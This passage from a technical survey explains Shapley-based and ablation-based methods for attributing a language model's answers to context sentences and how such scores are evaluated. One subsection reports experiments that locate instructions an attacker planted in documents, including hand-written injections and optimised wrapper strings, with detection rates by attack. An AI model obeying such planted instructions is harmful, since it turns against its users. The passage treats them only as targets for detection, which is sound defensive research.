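Suppose three sources, D, E and F, have ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for one point. Cut the rating scale at those three numbers. The part from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.3 to v if the subset contains at least one source that reaches it. E and F both do, and either is enough, so by symmetry they get 0.15 each. D does not reach it and is a null player there. Adding up the parts gives the Shapley values:

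| Part of the scale | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Shapley value | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.617 |

Averaging over all six orders gives the same numbers. In general, if the m ratings are sorted from lowest to highest as s₁ to sₘ, with s₀ = 0, the source in position r receives

φᵣ = Σ (sₖ − sₖ₋₁) / (m − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to r.

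The denominator is the number of sources that reach that part of the scale. The software only has to sort the ratings and go through them once, so this step takes almost no time even for thousands of sources.

MaxShapley's model calls are mostly ratings, one for each source on each key point. Six sources and four key points need 24 ratings, plus the calls that produce the key points. Exact Shapley values for graded answers need 64 new answers and 64 grades for the same six sources. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, MaxShapley used 5.4 per cent as many tokens as the exact calculation. KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to match human labels equally well, and four to nine times as many, depending on the question set, to match the exact calculation's ranking equally well.

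These comparisons probably exaggerate the saving over sampling methods. The exact calculation stored one grade per set of sources, but the sampling methods stored a separate grade for each order of the same sources. In a trial on ten questions, storing grades by order tripled the number of tokens. Some of KernelSHAP's extra token use may therefore come from this difference in storage.

The form of v also limits what the scores can show, because v adds up the key points and so gives a fact the same value whether or not the other facts are present. If the key points for Mira Dahl are her birthplace and the river at Orvik, A alone has a value of 1/2, although the model could not answer from A alone. The scores for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as when B and C form a cluster.

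Taking the highest rating also assumes that one source can support a key point by itself. For example, calculating the total running time of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 558 minutes, requires the length of each film. If the judge gives each film's page 0.3, which its instructions define as minimal support, v for all three pages is also 0.3, even though together they prove the claim. A source also can't have a negative score, however misleading it is.

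A second source that fully supports a point adds nothing to v. Patel and colleagues propose a variant that adds credit for confirmation by multiplying each part of the scale by 1 + λ(t − 1), where t is the number of sources in the subset that reach it. With λ = 0.5, B and C would each score 0.375 instead of 0.25. Patel and colleagues warn that the variant can mislead when the retrieved passages are copies of one another.

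Such ratings measure how well a source supports the answer, not whether it caused the model to give that answer. MaxShapley's scores would be the same if the model had ignored every source and produced the same answer from memory.

### Nearest neighbours in place of the model

*TokenShapley* (July 2025) also computes exact Shapley values for a substitute, the simple predictor described earlier. For every token in the context, the software stores the token and a vector representing the text before it, for instance from the start of the sentence. The nearest neighbours are the stored vectors closest to the vector for the question and the answer so far, and closer neighbours count more in the predictor's vote.

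All the reported experiments use a single neighbour, so v(S) is 1 if the closest token in S matches the answer token and 0 otherwise. Suppose the answer token is "Lenna", and the three closest context tokens are, in order, "Lenna" from B, "Orvik" from A and "Lenna" from C. Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. "Orvik" has a negative value because adding it when only the "Lenna" from C is present makes it the closest token, and the prediction becomes wrong.

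The time to compute all the scores is proportional to the number of context tokens with one neighbour, and to the square of that number with several. The method needs no further runs of the language model. It stores about 100 kilobytes of vectors per question on Natural Questions.

The first assumption is that the predictor and the language model rely on the same tokens. The stored vectors have 768 dimensions, while the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, one of the models tested, have 4,096, so the vectors seem to come from a smaller, separate encoder. If so, the method does not examine the internal state of the model it explains. The second assumption is that the answer token appears in the context. If a model writes "34 years old" from a source that gives a birth year, the context contains no "34", and every context token scores 0 for that part of the answer.

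To score a sentence, the method adds the values of its tokens. The additivity axiom justifies adding values over the tokens of the answer, but adding them over the tokens of a sentence doesn't give the sentence's Shapley value. For example, B and C have Shapley values of 1/6 each, which add up to 1/3, but the single source formed by merging them has a Shapley value of 1/2.

### Learning to predict ablations from attention

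When a transformer processes a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, which sets how much information the head takes from it. The weights cost nothing extra, since the model computes them anyway. Averaging them over all heads gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others, among them Phi-3.5-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (April 2025), Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, scores a source i as

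score(i) = Σ θₕ × aₕ(i), summed over all heads h.

Here aₕ(i) is head h's attention to the source's tokens, averaged over the answer's tokens, and θₕ is that head's learned coefficient. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it and reuses them for every later answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from ablations on 2,000 training examples. For each example, they run the model 32 times with a random half of the tokens hidden. They choose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with the logit of the answer's probability. The training takes about 64,000 runs. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. *ContextCite* with 32 ablations per answer reaches the same number of runs after 2,000 answers,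 so AT2 takes less computation overall when there are more than about 2,000 answers to score.

AT2's training target is close to a Banzhaf value, because each token is equally likely to be kept or removed. For a single answer, the linear scores that correlate best with the logit over all subsets are proportional to its Banzhaf values but not necessarily equal to them, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. AT2 scores can therefore rank the sentences behind one answer, but their total doesn't measure the sentences' combined contribution.

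AT2 assumes that the same attention heads are informative for new questions. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on tokens also worked for sentences. Each model needs its own coefficients, though, so the training must be repeated for a different model. AT2 also needs the attention weights, which companies that sell access to a model rarely provide.

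A harder limitation is that AT2 makes no new ablations when it scores an answer. The attention weights come from the full prompt, and a head may give a sentence heavy weight even if the model would have written the same answer without it. Training corrects for this only to the extent that such cases have a recognisable pattern across heads.

### Faster leave-one-out scores

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out runs. According to Liaw and colleagues, its main techniques are caching, hierarchical scoring and smaller proxy models.

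Caching works because a language model processes text from left to right. If the software deletes sentence 15 of 20, the model's internal results for the first 14 sentences stay the same, and only the text after the gap needs processing again. Over all 20 deletions, caching halves the number of context sentences to process, and the scores don't change.

Hierarchical scoring first removes whole sections, then examines individual sentences only in the sections whose removal had an effect. If two sections state the same fact, it may skip both, because leave-one-out gives each a low score.

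A proxy is a smaller model that computes the scores in place of the original. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, using a proxy leaves the number of runs the same but reduces the compute per run. The scores describe the smaller model, which may have learned fewer facts in training and so may depend on sentences the larger model doesn't need.

### Estimating every deletion from a few sketches

Liaw and colleagues showed in November 2026 that leave-one-out need not take more model calls as the number of sources grows. They give each source a variable, wᵢ, between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the attention to that source by 1 − wᵢ in every layer, so 0 leaves the source in place and 1 removes it. Later text keeps its position, whereas deleting the source would shift it.

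Let f(w) be the log-probability of the answer when the dials are set to w. One backward pass through the model, the calculation used in training, gives the slope of f for every dial at once. If f were linear, these slopes would give every leave-one-out score. In practice f curves, so the algorithm also estimates the higher-order terms of its Taylor series.

The second-order terms form an n × n table T, and leave-one-out needs only the diagonal entries, Tᵢᵢ. Computing the whole table would take too long, so the algorithm draws a random complex number gᵢ for each source, with mean 0 and mean squared size 1. A single call, termed a sketch in the paper, returns the sum of Tᵢⱼgⱼ over all j, for every source i. Multiplying that sum by the complex conjugate of gᵢ gives Tᵢᵢ|gᵢ|², which averages to Tᵢᵢ, plus terms that average to zero. One sketch therefore gives a rough estimate for every source,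 and averaging several improves it. The algorithm also uses these sketches to obtain the higher-order terms and find the sources with the noisiest estimates. It then removes those sources one at a time and measures the effect exactly.

For an error of at most about ε on every source, with 99 per cent probability, the number of calls is on the order of

√log(1/ε) / ε,

or n if that is smaller. Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: no algorithm that learns about f only through its values, slopes and directional derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms, for which each call reveals little more than the product of T and a chosen vector. Finding all the leave-one-out scores then means finding the diagonal of a random matrix from a few such products. The bound doesn't rule out faster algorithms that use the model's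 internal structure in other ways.

The constant factor is large. With the settings in the proof, reaching an ε of 1/16 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 19,500 calls. For any prompt with fewer sources than this, the algorithm as analysed removes each source in turn. A sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it includes a backward pass and several orders of derivatives. Settings chosen for a proof are usually cautious, though, and the experiment used only eight sketches.

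The guarantee depends on an assumption that the paper calls stability. For every order r and every positive number B, the Taylor coefficients must satisfy

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ,

where ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of order r. The bound α(B) must not grow with the length of the prompt. The actual error guarantee is ε × α(4), so it weakens when sources interact strongly.

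In the Mira Dahl example, the simplest smooth version of v is (1 − w_A)(1 − w_B w_C). Its third-order term alone makes α(4) at least 26, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require an ε below 0.004.

Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B with one prompt of 12 short news items. The question was what colour a heated coating turns, and only the seventh item gave the answer. They measured the exact effect of removing that item, then kept it in the prompt while sketching the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability. Their sketches varied less between trials than those of an earlier technique that used the same number of calls.

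The paper describes the experiment as "extremely minimal" and notes that 12 direct runs may be faster. The experiment also did not cover the difficult case, because the 11 sketched items were all irrelevant to the question. A test with several sentences that repeat or complete one another would show whether stability holds in that case. Even a perfect sketch would have the same weakness as leave-one-out and give B and C a score of 0.

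### Which scores are still Shapley values

Only the methods that group text still apply a form of Shapley's rule to the model's own behaviour, and the scores they give single sentences are generally not Shapley values. MaxShapley and *TokenShapley* compute exact Shapley values, but for a substitute for that behaviour. AT2, AttriBoT and the sketching algorithm use other rules to estimate the effects of removing text.

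| Method | Rule | What v describes | Cost of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, then sentences | Owen value | The model | Sampled runs at each level |
| Clusters | Shapley value per cluster, divided equally | The model | 2ᶜ subset values for c clusters |
| TracLLM | Mean of the largest contributions | The model | Runs grow with log n |
| MaxShapley | Shapley value | A judge's ratings | One rating per source and key point |
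| *TokenShapley* | Shapley value | A nearest-neighbour predictor | No further runs of the model |
| AT2 | Roughly proportional to the Banzhaf value | The model, as predicted from attention | Under half a run, after 64,000 for training |
| AttriBoT | Leave-one-out | The model or a smaller proxy | Up to n + 1 cheaper runs |
| Sketching | Leave-one-out | The model | Independent of n for very long prompts |

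## Checking the scores by removing sentences and by using them

The methods described so far can give different scores for the same prompt, and there is no list of correct scores to compare them with. Researchers instead check whether removing high-scoring sentences makes the answer much less likely, and whether the scores help with practical tasks such as catching a false answer. The removal tests are easy to run, but some attribution methods come close to optimising for them by design.

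### Top-k drop and LDS

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the top-k drop with *ContextCite* in 2024. The software removes the k highest-scoring sentences together and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

top-k drop = log p(R | N, Q) − log p(R | N without the top k, Q).

N is the set of all sources, and a larger drop is better. Their other test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), comes from work by Park and colleagues on tracing a model's predictions to its training examples. The software draws random subsets S₁ to Sₘ, adds up the scores of the sentences in each, and checks whether the sums put the subsets in the same order as the measured probabilities do:

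LDS = ρ({p(R | S₁, Q), …, p(R | Sₘ, Q)}, {τ(S₁), …, τ(Sₘ)}).

Here τ(S) is the sum of the scores in S, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In the earlier Mira Dahl example, the invented probabilities were 0.001 with no sentences or with A alone, 0.2 with B, C or both but not A, and 0.8 with A and at least one of the others. With log-probability as v, the Shapley values are 0.92 for A and 2.88 each for B and C. The leave-one-out scores are 1.39 for A and 0 each for B and C.

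For k = 1, removing the sentence with the highest leave-one-out score, A, lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop of 1.39 in log-probability. Removing the sentence with the highest Shapley value, B or C, causes no drop. For k = 2, the Shapley ranking gives the larger drop, 6.68, because both B and C are removed. The leave-one-out ranking removes A and one of the others, and the drop is still 1.39.

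Three sentences have only eight subsets, so the LDS can use them all. Tied subsets share the average of their ranks:

| Sentences kept | Probability | Rank | Sum of Shapley values | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 2.88 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 2.88 | 3.5 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 7 | 3.80 | 5.5 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 7 | 3.80 | 5.5 |
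| B and C | 0.2 | 4 | 5.76 | 7 |
| All three | 0.8 | 7 | 6.68 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.80, and the main error is the high sum for B and C. Leave-one-out scores give 0.52. Giving all three sentences the same score does better than either, at 0.85, because here a prompt with more sentences usually makes the answer more likely. This effect matters less in long prompts. If two of 42 sentences matter equally and the rest don't matter at all, identical scores reach an LDS of only about 0.2, though that is still a better baseline than zero.

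Neither test depends on the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither the top k sentences nor the order of the sums, and the tests also fail to detect many less regular distortions. A method can therefore do well on both tests and still divide the credit in the wrong proportions.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The top-k drop tests necessity, which is whether removing the top sentences destroys the answer. Sufficiency is whether the top sentences alone restore it. In the Mira Dahl example, B and C together are necessary, because the probability falls to 0.001 without them, but they aren't sufficient, because alone they give only 0.2. A and B alone give 0.8, which is sufficient, but without them the model can still guess the answer from C with a probability of 0.2.

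Researchers had already used this pair of tests on text classifiers, where the necessity test is called comprehensiveness. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over prompts that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of k.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, one can apply both tests to newly generated answers. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) run the model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others. They measure how much of the original statement remains in each new answer and take the difference. But they select every sentence with a positive score, so the number selected varies from method to method.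 If a method gave every sentence a positive score, the test would compare the full prompt with an empty one, and the method would get close to the best possible result. Selecting the same number of sentences, k, for every method avoids this problem.

Trinh and colleagues replace the probability of the original answer with accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

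necessity = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

Subtracting the accuracy with no context excludes the questions the model can answer anyway. One test applied these measures to multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages. On Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. The model did as well with those three as with all six, but it kept more than half of the accuracy gain from context with only the other three, so the information was evidently present more than once.

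TracLLM had the best combined result in seven of nine settings, and part of its lead may come from how it computes scores. In the version Trinh and colleagues used, a passage's score is either twice its leave-one-out score or the rise in log-probability when the passage is the only context, whichever is larger. That rise is itself a sufficiency test for one passage, and TracLLM had a large lead in sufficiency for k = 1 on Qwen3-32B, where it scored 0.86 and the other methods scored 0.56 to 0.62.

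### What the removal tests have found

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Each TyDi QA question is about a single Wikipedia article, and the contexts average 166 sentences. HotpotQA questions need facts from several short documents, and the contexts average 42 sentences. CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarise, which average 32 sentences. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini wrote the answers. The software split each answer into sentences, scored the sources for each sentence separately, and averaged the results.

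With 32 ablations, *ContextCite* matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity between source and answer. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. More ablations improved the scores further. When the units were single words instead of sentences, *ContextCite* still matched or beat the alternatives, but its LDS was lower. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer depends on more words than sentences, or because words depend more strongly on one another, and a linear model can't represent that dependence.

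In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues applied the same tests to four methods on three models. Their results for HotpotQA were:

| Method | Top-1 drop, LLaMA 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3-8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3-32B | LDS, LLaMA 3 8B | LDS, Qwen3-8B | LDS, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ContextCite* | 41.66 | 45.20 | 26.51 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| *TokenShapley* | 0.88 | 3.47 | 1.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
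| AttriBoT | 23.29 | 92.24 | 27.02 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 22.32 | 88.65 | 25.79 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

*ContextCite* had the highest LDS in every combination of model and dataset, including the smaller tests on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and *TokenShapley* had the lowest. *TokenShapley* runs no ablations, and its LDS on HotpotQA was no better than one would expect from giving every sentence the same score. Its LDS was higher on TyDi QA and Natural Questions, between 0.39 and 0.58. On TyDi QA with Qwen3-8B, its top-5 drop was larger than *ContextCite*'s (140 against 120). The ranking of methods therefore depends on the dataset and the test.

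For LLaMA 3 8B on HotpotQA, ContextCite's top-1 drop is almost twice AttriBoT's. This is surprising because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and exact leave-one-out scores must give the largest possible top-1 drop for every answer. On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, AttriBoT is ahead, as expected, by about 5 per cent or less on all three models. Either AttriBoT's approximation failed badly on HotpotQA, or the two methods were not tested on the same answers and the same division into sources. The HotpotQA result for LLaMA 3 8B is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

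### Are the tests circular?

Trinh and colleagues object that the removal tests favour methods built from the same measurements. The Shapley value optimises neither the top-1 drop nor LDS, but leave-one-out matches the top-1 drop exactly, because by definition it gives its highest score to the sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most. *ContextCite* closely matches LDS. It chooses its weights to predict the answer's logit when each sentence has an even chance of being removed. LDS measures how well the summed weights predict the order of the answer's probabilities, which is also the order of its logits, under more ablations of the same kind.

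In two studies that compared estimators, the method that did better was the one whose target was closer to what the test measured. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their method identified sentences with larger top-k drops than KernelSHAP did, especially with few ablations. Nematov and colleagues measured closeness to exact Shapley values and found that KernelSHAP did better. The studies also differ in other ways, such as the number of sources.

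Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, take the objection further. Any test that needs only the model, the input and the scores can be optimised directly, by searching for the scores that do best on it. They tried this on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their search built up a ranking of the words one at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They then removed the words in order of importance and averaged the fall in the predicted probability over all the steps:

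| Ranking | Average fall in probability | Predictions reversed by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 25.0% |
| LIME, a weighted linear fit | 0.682 | 25.5% |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 0.612 | 23.0% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 26.4% |
| Random | 0.218 | 3.4% |

Leave-one-out is best when one word is removed, as it must be, and the worst of the four methods when removals accumulate.

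The search's rankings also did well on tests it had not optimised, which suggests that it does not merely exploit the test. Zhou and Shah trained classifiers on reviews with random labels and planted words or sentences that revealed the label, so they knew what the classifier had to rely on. The search found these clues about as well as the other methods did. Zhou and Shah conclude that a definition of importance and a test of importance are interchangeable, so if importance is defined as the fall in probability, maximising that fall is a valid way to find what is important.

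The objection is only partly right, because contributive attribution is about what happens when sources are removed, so measuring removals is a fair test of it. The tests can show whether a fast method reproduces the removal effects that a slow one would measure, but not whether leave-one-out, Banzhaf or Shapley scores are the right ones, because each test favours a particular scoring rule.

LDS is easier to defend than the top-1 drop because the software fits *ContextCite* to 32 ablations and tests it on others. A context of 42 sentences has more than four trillion subsets, so the test ablations are unlikely to repeat those used for fitting. A linear model that had only memorised its 32 ablations would fail the test, as would one for an answer that depends on strong interactions between context sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few ablations to test the scores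 whenever someone needs to rely on them for a particular answer.

Random ablations mostly keep about half of the sentences, so a high LDS on unseen ablations is weak evidence of how well the scores predict the effect of removing one sentence from the full prompt or keeping only the best two. The unseen ablations also share any distortion in the ablations used to fit the scores. If deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, a good linear model will predict the resulting change in probability, which will raise its LDS. Removal effects may also be a poor guide to where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), scores based on removing passages were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing answers drawn from the context from answers drawn from memory.

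*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much these tests depend on the model's behaviour on incomplete inputs. Its procedure raises a classifier's confidence when the input contains only the selected words and lowers it when they are missing. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores improve, although the explanations and the predictions on complete inputs stay the same. Comparing the scores of two models can therefore be misleading even with the same attribution method.

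### Checking answers and shortening the prompt

Zhou and Shah prefer to judge explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to a practical task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested *ContextCite* on three such tasks. In the first, Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and *ContextCite* used 256 ablations to find the highest-scoring sentences for each answer. The software then turned the question and answer into a statement and prompted the same model to judge whether those sentences justified it. The verification score was the model's probability of replying "yes".

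These scores separated correct from incorrect answers much better than scores from the same procedure with the whole context. The reasoning is that a statement is suspect if the sentences that caused it don't support it. But the only comparison was with the whole context, so some of the gain may come from giving the model less text. A comparison with equally few sentences, chosen by their similarity to the statement, would have shown how much of the gain depends on choosing sentences by their contribution.

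In the second task, the model answered each question again using only the top-scoring sentences. Keeping 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA, or 8 to 128 on Natural Questions, raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model can find the right sentences and still misread them because of the surrounding text. Removing that text helps with this kind of error, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentences, since those are kept.

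### Finding planted instructions

The third task was to find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. This escapes the circularity objection, because the experimenter knows which text was planted without running any ablations. *ContextCite* ranked it first in more than 95 per cent of cases overall, but the rate varied with the attack:

| Attack | Model | Successful attacks tested | Planted text ranked first |
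|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% |
| Optimised string that causes a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% |
| Instruction inside an optimised wrapper | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.9% |

The last attack supplies more than two thirds of the cases and so dominates the overall figure.

In one of the failures, the planted instruction was to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model changed one detail and took the rest from the article, so the article's sentences may well have contributed more to the answer than the instruction did. In another, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and *ContextCite* attributed the refusal mainly to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted string, so the attribution was right, although the test counts it as an error.

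All the cases were successful attacks, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. Every prompt, even a harmless one, has a top-ranked sentence, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that a person inspect the top few. A planted instruction is an unusually easy target, because a single piece of text changes the whole answer. Finding one is little evidence of how well a method would divide credit among A, B and C.

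### Shapley values for pruning

*Shapley Context Pruning* (July 2026) uses Shapley values to shorten the prompt before the language model sees it. At that stage no answer exists to explain, so v comes from a separate network with three million parameters:

v(S) = g(Σ h(c)), summed over the sentences c in S.

A small neural network, h, turns the embeddings of a sentence and the question into a list of numbers, and another, g, turns the sum of those lists into one value. Training adjusts both networks until the sentences that people marked as supporting the answer have higher Shapley values than the others, by a margin of 0.15. For a new question, the software estimates the values from 50 random orders of the sentences and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

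GPT-5.4 then answered questions from about half of each context. The table gives the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Context | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.791 | 0.859 | 0.533 |
| Half, by Shapley values | 0.774 | 0.852 | 0.466 |
| Half, by Provence, a trained pruning model | 0.756 | 0.785 | 0.463 |
| Half, by BM25, which matches words | 0.734 | 0.767 | 0.372 |

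The Shapley method lost the least accuracy, though its lead over Provence on MuSiQue is negligible. Pruning never improved on the complete context here, whereas it had helped Llama-3-8B in 2024. Irrelevant text probably affects a stronger model less, and losing text it needs probably lowers its accuracy more. A separate comparison in the paper, graded by a language model, deserves little weight. It shows GPT-5.4 improving from 0.589 to 0.861 on HotpotQA, but the lower score means the judge accepted only 59 per cent of answers when 79 per cent match the reference exactly, which seems implausible.

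The paper also reports leave-one-out scores from the same trained network, so the two methods differ only in the credit rule. On HotpotQA, the chance that a supporting sentence outranked an irrelevant one was 0.784 with Shapley values and 0.779 with leave-one-out. On MS MARCO, both were 0.773. Leave-one-out took about half the time. In a harder test, the software had to keep all five sentences planted in a long text. Leave-one-out succeeded in 68.5 per cent of cases on average, compared with 65.5 per cent for Shapley values from 50 orders and 68.8 per cent from 1,000.

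The main evidence for using the Shapley value is therefore an invented example about a hospital's dosage rules, in which two of the facts are each stated in two sentences. Leave-one-out scored those four sentences between −0.1 and 0.1, while their Shapley values were between 0.5 and 0.8. The example shows a weakness of leave-one-out, but the benchmark results suggest that this weakness rarely changed which sentences were kept.

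### Why a useful score can be a poor measure of contribution

To prune a prompt, a score only has to separate sentences worth keeping from the rest. The scores in *Shapley Context Pruning* do this without any information about the model that will write the answer, so they would be the same however much that model relied on each sentence. BM25 uses even less information, since it only compares words. Yet in the paper's test, which hid one or two facts in a long text and kept 30 per cent of it, BM25 always preserved the hidden sentences, which shared keywords with the question.

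Training a network on a dataset's own labels did not guarantee better answers either. On MuSiQue, a network trained on its labels ranked the labelled sentences very well, but GPT-5.4 matched the reference in 44.1 per cent of cases using the sentences that network selected, compared with 46.6 per cent using those selected by a network trained on MS MARCO. The paper attributes this to MuSiQue's labels, which mark whole paragraphs as supporting even when only one or two of their sentences are.

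Conversely, exact contribution scores can be bad for pruning. In the Mira Dahl example, B and C have the two highest Shapley values for the log-probability. Keeping only those two would give the model the river's name twice and no link to her birthplace, and the probability of the right answer would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Keeping A with either B or C would leave it at 0.8. The Shapley values correctly divide the rise in log-probability among the sentences, but they don't measure how well a given pair of sentences works together.

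## Checking the scores against human judgements

Removal tests compare attribution scores with the model's behaviour. Researchers also compare the scores with people's judgements of the same text. The result depends on whether they ask people to judge a sentence's relevance to the question, its support for the answer, or its contribution to the answer. A careful reader can judge relevance and support from the text alone, but contribution also depends on the model, which the reader can't see.

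### What people can judge from the text

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, gave two annotators written rules that separated relevance from support. A retrieved chunk counted as useful if it meaningfully helped to answer the question, even if it covered only part of it. A statement counted as supported if the chunks contained it or clearly and directly implied it. The annotators could not look anything up or rely on what they already knew. A sentence can pass one test and fail the other. For example, "The river in Orvik floods every spring" is relevant to the question about Mira Dahl's birthplace, but it doesn't support the answer because it doesn't name the river.

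Suppose two models read sentences A, B and C and both answer "the Lenna". The first finds that Dahl was born in Orvik and then looks for Orvik's river. The second repeats the only river named in the prompt. Sentence A contributed only to the first model's answer, but a reader sees the same question, sentences and answer in both cases and can only guess what each model used. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) therefore argue that people cannot assess whether an explanation reflects a model's internal reasoning.

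These two standards are usually called faithfulness and plausibility. Scores are faithful to the extent that they reflect what drives the model's output, and plausible to the extent that they match what people judge to be the important evidence. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal such as making a more accurate decision. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive but still misrepresent the model, and so give users unwarranted confidence. Rehman and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether the retrieved text supports the answer, which a reader can check.

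Researchers have often tested explanations only for plausibility. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) notes that earlier studies took crowdworkers' explanations as the ground truth, although an explanation that people find convincing may not describe the model. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) tests different kinds of judgement separately. It matches each sentence of an answer to candidate passages, mainly by shared words and similar embeddings, and reports that this matching score is far from the best predictor of whether people consider a sentence supported.

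### Measuring agreement

People usually label each source yes or no, while an attribution method gives it a number. The simplest comparison takes the set T of the k highest-scoring sources and the set R that people marked:

precision at k = |T ∩ R| / k

recall at k = |T ∩ R| / |R|

Jaccard overlap = |T ∩ R| / |T ∪ R|.

Suppose people marked two of six sources, and a method's top two include one of them. Precision is 1/2, and the Jaccard overlap is 1/3 because the two sets share one source and together contain three. Choosing two sources at random would give an average precision of 1/3 and an average Jaccard overlap of 0.24. All three measures ignore the size of the scores, so a method that gives one source 99 per cent of the credit can do as well as one that gives it 51 per cent.

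Rank correlation compares the whole order of the sources, so it suits graded ratings better than yes-or-no labels, which leave most pairs of sources tied. It is also sensitive to the order of sources that hardly matter. When Patel and colleagues set scores below 0.05 to zero, the overlap with human labels changed by at most 0.05, but the rank correlation between MaxShapley and exact Shapley values rose by as much as 0.11.

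The labels themselves contain disagreements. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, and some of it would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same share of "yes" labels but assigned them at random. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators who labelled sources for Patel and colleagues agreed on 85 per cent of labels for HotpotQA, 86 per cent for MS MARCO and 92 per cent for MuSiQue. If each annotator labelled two of every six sources "yes", p_e is 0.56, and kappa is about 0.66 for HotpotQA and 0.82 for MuSiQue.

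Such disagreement limits how a method's score can be interpreted. On the same assumption, and with the disagreements spread evenly over the questions, raw agreement of 85 per cent corresponds to an average Jaccard overlap of only about 0.70 between the two annotators. A method that reaches 0.70 against one person's labels therefore matches them about as well as another person's labels do. Any further gain may come from matching that annotator's habits. Patel and colleagues had the annotators settle their differences and used the agreed labels, which removes careless errors but also hides the cases where the text is ambiguous.

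Kappa can be misleading when nearly all labels are the same. In one test by Rehman and colleagues, one annotator judged all 30 statements supported and the other judged 29 supported. They agreed on 29 of the 30 statements (96.7 per cent), but the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is also 29/30, so kappa is 0. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance agreement, uses a lower estimate of it when one label dominates, and gives 0.97. When labels are this unbalanced, neither coefficient is informative without the label counts.

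The same study shows how high raw agreement can mislead. A language model acting as judge agreed with the annotators on 90 to 93 per cent of the statements extracted from generated answers, but kappa between the judge and the annotators was only −0.01 to 0.30, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 between the two annotators. Nearly all the statements were supported, and the judge and the annotators seldom picked the same ones as unsupported. This matters for MaxShapley because it calculates its scores from a language model's ratings of support. Patel and colleagues used different models and instructions, but their judge could also agree with people on most sources and still miss the few that fail to support a claim.

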